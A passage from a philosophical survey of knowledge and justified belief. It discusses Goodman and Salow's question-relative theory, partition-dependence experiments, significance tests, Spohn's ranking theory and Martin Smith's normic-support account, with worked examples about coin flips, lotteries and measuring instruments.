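The shifts matter especially for Hong's Socraticism, on which we know little in any one context. Xin's book includes the claims that there is a dog in her backyard and that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. If we ask when the battle took place, we can truly say that she knows the date, but relative to that question she may know nothing about the dog beyond what her evidence entails. So most of our statements about knowledge can be true only if the question changes appropriately when we change topic. Hong argues that his view still has less serious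 drawbacks than the other ways of solving the preface paradox for knowledge while keeping closure.

### Do people's judgements follow the categories they are offered?

Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates depend on how a question divides the possibilities, an effect they call partition dependence. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published well-known experiments on it in 2003. One can ask for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, or for the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, which suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and gives each possibility equal probability will answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second.

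Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, summarise the original results. Each participant saw only one kind of wording:

| Task | Measure | Two-way wording | Many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging events they knew little about | Share of answers that gave every one of the many possibilities equal probability | 19% (41 people) | 49% (53 people) |
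| Judging a job candidate's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter | Median estimate | 0.40 (32 people) | 0.23 (41 people) |
| Choosing between two options | Share who chose the riskier one | 23% (74 people) | 11% (70 people) |

Ding and Feldman repeated most of these experiments with 603 American participants online. They again found partition dependence in most of the estimates, including those about the job candidate, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for partition dependence in one of the scenarios about unfamiliar events or in the choice between options.

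Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people's estimates were biased towards giving equal probability to every event on a list. The bias occurred with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then don't adjust them enough.

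*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model, which mixes a person's support for an event with a prior belief that gives each alternative the same probability. Suppose the prior gets a quarter of the weight, and a bettor's information alone would give a horse a 2 per cent chance of winning. In a race with five horses, his estimate would be 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 6.5 per cent. With twelve horses, it would be about 3.6 per cent.

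Real bettors seem to make errors in this direction. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in market prices, where well-informed traders might be expected to correct other people's mistakes. They used four sources of data:

- a two-hour laboratory experiment,
- a field experiment lasting several weeks, on basketball and football World Cup events,
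- prices in markets where traders bet on economic statistics,
- the odds in horse races.

Sonnemann and colleagues found clear evidence of the effect in both experiments and consistent evidence in the other two sources. According to Caltech, where Camerer works, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001, and bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. The researchers accept that a different theory might explain any one of the four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all.

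These studies are about credence, the probability a person assigns to something. They offer some support for the idea that the wording of a question can make people adopt a partition, which theories based on the question under discussion need. But in Goodman and Salow's theory, the question affects only the ranking of worlds and leaves all probabilities unchanged. In the experiments, the wording changed the probabilities people assigned, which looks like a mistake, since both wordings describe the same event.

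We therefore can't tell from these results whether belief depends on a question when credence stays fixed. An experimenter could test this by giving participants a case with known chances, such as a hundred flips of a fair coin, and varying the question before asking what an observer believes or knows. The raffle experiments described earlier came closer, since they affected people's sense of certainty more than their estimates, but they didn't vary the question about a single raffle.

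### The comparison with significance tests

Classical statistics has long faced a similar dependence. In a significance test, a statistician calculates the probability, assuming some hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, a result often counts as significant if this probability, the p-value, is at most 0.05.

Goodman and Salow's rule works in much the same way when the hypothesis is part of the evidence. A person discards an answer when the probabilities of the more probable answers add up to at least t, which means that the probabilities of that answer and all others no more probable add up to at most 1 − t. For a hundred fair flips at t = 0.95, she discards totals of 39 heads or fewer and 61 or more. If "extreme" means "improbable", these are exactly the totals that would be significant evidence that the coin isn't fair in a test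 at the 5 per cent level.

To say which results are extreme, the statistician has to choose a test statistic, a number calculated from the data. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in a row and then tails three times in a row. If the statistic is the number of heads, the p-value is the probability of at least nine heads in twelve fair flips:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 ≈ 0.073

This isn't significant. But one could instead count how often the coin switches between heads and tails. It switched once, and only 24 of the 4,096 possible sequences have at most one switch, so the p-value is about 0.006. A test statistic groups sequences by its value, just as a question groups worlds by its answer.

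The result also depends on the stopping rule. If the experimenter had planned to flip the coin until it landed tails three times, the relevant probability would be that of needing at least twelve flips. This happens when the first eleven contain at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 ≈ 0.033

The result is now significant, although the coin landed exactly as before. Goodman and Salow, who see the same kind of dependence in their own theory, cite a 2022 survey by Matthew Kotzen on how the choice of test statistic affects results.

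The comparison shows that the problem isn't peculiar to Goodman and Salow's theory, but it may not reassure critics. Many Bayesians regard the role of the stopping rule as a reason to reject significance tests, because the probability of this exact sequence, given any particular bias of the coin, is the same under both plans. Statisticians can also choose the statistic and the stopping rule before they collect any data, so that they can't pick whichever gives the result they want. Goodman and Salow don't provide a similar safeguard. If the question depends on the conversation, it may change after the evidence is in, perhaps because somebody has pointed out an awkward result.

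## Can plausibility be explained without probability?

Goodman and Salow need a question because splitting a world divides its probability among the parts. Some other measures of plausibility don't work this way, so a theorist who uses one can add detail to the worlds without choosing a question first. But the theorist then has to say what makes one world more plausible than another.

### Ranks instead of probabilities

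The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced the best-known measure of this kind, ranking theory, in 1988. Franz Huber explains it in the handbook edited by Pettigrew and Weisberg. A rank is a whole number, zero or more, that measures how firmly a person disbelieves something (a contradiction has infinite rank). A proposition is only as implausible as its least implausible world, so

rank(A or B) = the smaller of rank(A) and rank(B)

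A person believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0.

Suppose the computer's owner distinguishes two worlds, one in which the computer turns on and one in which the screen stays blank. She then splits the first into one world for each ten-digit number the computer could display.

| World | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| It turns on | 0.99999 | 0 |
| The screen stays blank | 0.00001 | 4 |
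| It turns on and displays a particular number | just under 0.0000000001 | 0 |

The probabilities of the ten billion new worlds must add up to 0.99999, but the worlds can all have rank 0. At least one of them must, since otherwise "it turns on" would no longer have rank 0. When we divide a world, its most plausible part keeps the world's rank, and no part can be more plausible than the whole was. So if A was more plausible than B, some part of A is more plausible than every part of B, however finely we divide them, and the owner still believes that her computer will turn on.

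Her beliefs also satisfy closure. If the negations of two propositions both have positive ranks, so does the disjunction of those negations, because its rank is the smaller of their two ranks. Friedman and Halpern describe a similar theory that uses degrees of possibility between 0 and 1, in which a set of worlds is as possible as its most possible member.

In this theory, a person also learns by removing the worlds that the evidence rules out and subtracting the rank of the evidence from the ranks of the others. If Ida ranks her worlds by the number of tails, HH has rank 0, HT and TH have rank 1, and TT has rank 2. When she learns that at least one flip landed tails, HT and TH move to 0 and TT to 1. Huber notes that believing a proposition could also require its negation to rank above some number higher than 0. If that number is 1, Ida at first believes that at least one flip lands heads,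 and gives this up when she learns about the tails, just as she did when a gap of two ranks was needed.

### Where do the ranks come from?

The rule about the smaller rank barely constrains how to rank the new parts of a world. If the owner gave rank 0 to the numbers beginning with 7 and rank 1 to the rest, she would believe that the number will begin with 7. If she gave the blank screen rank 0 and every other world rank 4, she would believe that her computer is broken. According to Huber, the axioms require only that her beliefs be consistent and that her conditional beliefs be too. Both rankings meet that requirement.

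Huber connects ranks to how firmly people hold their beliefs. Roughly, the rank of a disbelieved proposition is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the person stopped disbelieving it. This gives the numbers a meaning, but they measure how firmly someone holds her opinions, not how well her evidence supports them.

We also can't get ranks by rounding off probabilities. If a probability of about 10⁻ⁿ corresponded to rank n, the blank screen would have rank 5 and each number on the screen would have rank 10, but "it turns on" would have rank 0. That would violate the rule and bring back the original problem.

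The hundred fair flips cause more trouble. In ranking theory, the rank of a conjunction of independent propositions is the sum of their ranks. If the flips are independent and heads and tails both have rank 0 on every flip, all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences have rank 0 and the observer believes nothing about the outcome. She could instead give rank 0 to the sequences with 40 to 60 heads and rank 3 to the others. But if the first sixty flips all landed heads, the only rank-0 sequence left would be the one in which the last forty all land tails. She would then believe that the last forty flips will all land tails, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. Goodman and Salow avoid this mistake by recalculating the probabilities of the answers after each discovery. A ranking theorist can avoid it by giving all the sequences the same rank, but then the observer has no belief about the number of heads.

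### Smith's normic support

Martin Smith accepts that drawback, and he offers an account of what makes one world more plausible than another. On his account, evidence supports a proposition when, given that evidence, the proposition's falsity would call for more explanation than its truth. He calls this normic support and regards it as what justifies a belief. In terms of worlds, a person may believe whatever is true in all the most normal worlds compatible with her evidence. *Justification knowledge and normality* (2020) points out that "normal" here concerns explanation, not statistical frequency.

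The account gives a sensible result for the computer. If a machine that has always worked shows a blank screen, there must be some explanation, such as a dead battery. If it turns on and displays 4481920375, that needs no more explanation than any other number would. The owner may therefore believe that her computer will turn on, however long the number is.

Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, illustrates the view with an example adapted from L. Jonathan Cohen. A hundred people attended a concert for which only one ticket was sold. All we know about Joe is that he was there, so it is 99 per cent probable that he got in without paying. Most of us would still hesitate to say that he did, let alone punish him. Yet we would usually believe a witness who testified that she saw him climb the fence, although testimony may well be less than 99 per cent reliable. Smith's explanation is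 that Joe could be innocent despite the testimony only if the witness lied or made a mistake, whereas he could be innocent despite the statistics simply by being the one person who paid.

Lottery tickets are like Joe in the version without a witness. Some ticket has to win, and no ticket's winning needs more explanation than another's. However large the lottery, then, nobody may believe that a particular ticket will lose merely because of the odds. This blocks the lottery paradox, but Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, looks for reasons that don't depend on closure. Three of them are:

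- **Knowledge.** A justified belief should at least be one that could amount to knowledge in favourable circumstances. Someone who sees a red wall may fail to know that it is red because of a hidden red light, but without the light she would know. With the lottery, nothing unusual is needed to explain why she doesn't know that her ticket has lost.
- **Surprise.** If a belief is justified, it should be surprising to find out that it is false. But improbable events often aren't surprising. If dice with 12, 10 and 6 sides land on 11, 7 and 4, the chance of exactly this result was 1 in 720, and nobody should be amazed.
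- **Resilience.** A justified belief should put up some resistance to contrary evidence. If someone overhears a stranger say that ticket 5472 won, she may believe it at once, even if she had thought until then that this ticket was almost certain to lose.

The third argument is weaker than it looks, because probability explains the same reaction. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets, and the stranger names the winning one with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If ticket 5472 won, he names it with probability 0.9. If it lost, he names it with probability of only about 0.00001, because he could wrongly name any of 9,999 tickets. Once he has named 5472, the probability that it won is exactly 0.9. A Lockean can therefore say that the belief that 5472 lost had strong support, and that the stranger's remark was unusually strong evidence against it.

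The argument from knowledge is harder to answer in this way, but it relies on a contested view of justification. In *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, McGlynn argues against both Smith and Alexander Bird, who explain justification in terms of what a person would know if circumstances were favorable. McGlynn defends the traditional view that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it sufficiently likely, and thinks it gives a plausible account of lotteries.

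### How much does Smith's account rule out?

In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* (2025), Smith applies the account to a hundred fair coin flips. A random process produces a hundred heads as readily as any other sequence, so on his view that sequence needs no more explanation than the others, even if it looks remarkable. An observer is therefore not justified in believing that the coins won't all land heads, only in believing that it is extremely probable that they won't. Smith tentatively prefers this stance, which he calls "austere", to believing of every sequence that it won't occur, or believing this of only some sequences.

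He acknowledges that the austere stance may extend to other cases. The number of heads in a long series of flips models random error in a measuring instrument well. If an observer can't justifiably believe that the number of heads will be near fifty, it is unclear how Bjorn's scale could justify him in believing anything about his weight. Smith's theory would then rule out one of the most ordinary kinds of inductive belief.

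A similar difficulty arises for beliefs about the future. In *Coin trials*, Smith (2018) discusses a principle that Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne used to construct a puzzle. According to this principle, if someone knows that a coin is fair, and isn't justified in believing that it won't be flipped, she isn't justified in believing that it won't land tails. The difficulty with this harmless-sounding principle appears when a thousand fair coins lie in a row and someone flips them in order until one lands heads. An observer can't justifiably believe that the first coin won't land tails. If it does, the second coin will be flipped, so she can't justifiably believe that the second coin won't be flipped, and by the principle she can't justifiably believe that it won't land tails either. Repeating the argument shows that she can't justifiably believe that the last coin won't be flipped, although the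 chance of reaching it is 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹.

On Smith's account, statistical information can also destroy the justification for beliefs that people already have. Suppose the computer's owner reads that exactly one of the 100,000 machines in her batch has just failed, without learning which. The failure of her machine would now need no more explanation than the failure of any other. She is therefore no longer justified in believing that it will turn on, although the probability that it will is still 0.99999. Backes makes a general objection of this kind in *Normalcy, justification, and the easy-defeat problem*, arguing that theories based on normality let seemingly insignificant evidence defeat beliefs too easily. Smith can reply that the owner is now in a lottery situation, and that her evidence is no better than our evidence about Joe. But it is much harder to accept that she should stop expecting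 her computer to work than that we should refrain from accusing Joe.

Someone who shares Smith's judgements about such cases might still explain them differently. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* argues that, by Smith's own standards for choosing between theories, his examples support an account of justification in terms of explanation more than they support his own account.

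### Several kinds of abnormality

In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow mostly leave normality undefined, so they can rank possible errors by size without asking whether a larger error would need more explanation. One of their proposals is the multi-dimensional ranking described earlier, which treats a bad error in Bjorn's scale and a bad error in his thermometer as abnormal in different respects.

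It compares worlds as follows:

- One world is at least as normal as another when it is at least as normal on every dimension.
- It is sufficiently more normal when, in addition, it is sufficiently more normal on at least one dimension.

Many pairs of worlds are then incomparable. They are not tied, because neither is at least as normal as the other. (Friedman and Halpern's general framework also allows plausibilities that can't be compared.)

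Suppose, for example, that each instrument's error can be small, moderate or large, and that only the gap between small and large is sufficient. Bjorn discards every world with a large error, because some world is better in that respect and no worse in the other. He therefore believes neither instrument is badly wrong. Now suppose his scale is accurate but his thermometer is badly wrong. On Goodman and Salow's account of knowledge, he can't rule out any world that is compatible with his beliefs or at least as normal as the actual one. The table shows which worlds remain.

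| | Thermometer error small | Thermometer error moderate | Thermometer error large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale error small** | Possible | Possible | Possible (actual world) |
| **Scale error moderate** | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| **Scale error large** | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Every world in which the scale has a large error is ruled out, so Bjorn knows roughly how much he weighs even though he is wrong about his temperature.

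The result depends on the rule for knowledge. John Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein proposed a simpler rule, under which a person can rule out a world only if the actual world is sufficiently more normal. Suppose Bjorn's scale is exactly right and his thermometer is moderately wrong. The actual world isn't more normal than one with a perfect thermometer and a terrible scale, because the thermometer does better there. He couldn't rule that world out, so a moderate error about his temperature would keep him from knowing his weight. Goodman and Salow conclude that anyone who accepts several dimensions has to reject the simpler rule.

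### Must a belief be probable?

With many dimensions, Bjorn can end up believing something very improbable. Suppose that, for each instrument, a small error is ten times as probable as a moderate one and a moderate error ten times as probable as a large one. A large error then has a probability of 1/111. If the errors are independent, Bjorn's belief that no instrument is badly wrong has the following probability:

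| Number of instruments | Probability that none is badly wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 77 | just under 0.5 |
| 500 | about 0.011 |

Bjorn keeps the belief in every row. Sam Carter and Goldstein have proposed a further dimension that measures overall abnormality. With enough instruments, it counts as abnormal for none of them to have even a moderate error, so Bjorn can know that not everything is perfectly normal. But Goodman and Salow point out that the problem remains, because if every instrument's error is in fact small, he still knows that none of them is badly wrong, however improbable that was.

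Ranking theory and normic support both allow us to believe something that is more likely false than true, because both satisfy closure without requiring high probability. Smith defends this consequence in *Risky Belief* with an example. He has invited ten reliable people to a party, and all of them have said they will come. If each has a 90 per cent chance of attending, independently of the others, the probability that all ten will is about 0.35. Smith thinks he may still believe that they all will. The philosopher Paul Thorn has called the opposing principle, that we shouldn't believe what is more likely false than true, "about as secure as any conceptual claim" could be.

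Smith replies by asking how anyone could follow Thorn's principle. If someone believes that Peter is coming, that Shelley is coming, and so on through the list, she already seems to believe that they are all coming. She doesn't have to infer this, and we wouldn't wait for her to do so before saying she believes it. To avoid every belief with a probability below one half, she would have to avoid believing 176 conjunctions, since any group of seven or more guests is more likely than not to include someone who doesn't turn up. She could do that by no longer expecting four of the guests, but she has as much reason to trust those four as to trust the other six.

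This describes well how people talk about a party of ten, but it is less convincing as a claim that no one can believe of each guest that he or she will come without also believing that they all will. A host might pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Peter comes, and the same for each of the others, yet refuse to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they all come. Her behaviour makes sense, and it would be odd to insist that she believes all ten will be there. Smith could say that these bets reveal her probabilities and not her beliefs, but then her belief that all ten will come would not help her decide how to bet on it.

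His position is harder to accept when there are more guests. With a hundred equally reliable guests, the probability that they will all come is about 1 in 38,000. Rejecting the probability requirement would allow the host to believe that they will all come, and a historian to believe that her long book contains no mistakes. Goodman and Salow think it plausible that knowledge and justified belief require high probability, and count this in favour of their probabilistic account. But they have "no settled view" about whether it is better than the account with several dimensions. They think the answer depends on whether someone can give a reasonably constrained account of how the relevant question varies with context.

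### Which respects count?

An account with several dimensions is less sensitive to added detail than the simple theory. Suppose Bjorn's worlds also specify whether somebody next door sneezes, and that sneezing counts as slightly abnormal. For every world where the scale has a large error, there is another that matches it on sneezing but where the error is small, so he can still discard the first. Detail that varies independently of the instruments therefore does not change his beliefs about them.

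But his beliefs do depend on which respects of normality a theorist distinguishes. Suppose he weighs himself on two equally good scales, which read 175.4 and 177.4 pounds. Goodman and Salow suggest treating the two errors as a single respect by adding their squares. If a gap of one pound is sufficient for a single scale, Bjorn then believes he weighs between about 175.7 and 177.1 pounds.

If we treat the errors as two separate respects and let a gap of one pound in either be sufficient, all the weights between the two readings are incomparable, because moving from one reading towards the other increases one error and reduces the other. Bjorn therefore can't discard any of these weights. Outside the two readings, he can discard only the weights at least half a pound beyond the nearer one. So he believes that he weighs between 174.9 and 177.9 pounds, a range of three pounds, compared with two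 after the first weighing alone. The second measurement has made his belief less precise merely because the theorist counted two kinds of error instead of one.

It seems right to combine the two scales, since they measure the same thing, but not the scale and the thermometer. But that is a judgement about what the instruments measure, much like a choice of question. The same choice arises for the hundred flips. The observer can discard the possibility of a hundred heads if distance from fifty heads is a respect of normality, but not if the only respects are the results of the individual flips, since all the sequences are then equally normal. Smith, who thinks that none of the sequences needs special explanation, objects that we can't settle such disputes if normality is left undefined, because we would have to rely on the judgements about belief that are in dispute.

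Goodman and Salow also point out that normality often seems to follow probability. It is natural to rank Bjorn's possible weights by their distance from the reading because larger errors are less probable. If he had evidence that his scale tends to read ten pounds too high, the most normal weight would no longer be the one displayed. Smith could say that an accurate reading from such a scale would now need explaining. Someone who leaves normality undefined can also adjust the ranking, but doesn't explain why evidence about the probable size of an error should affect it.
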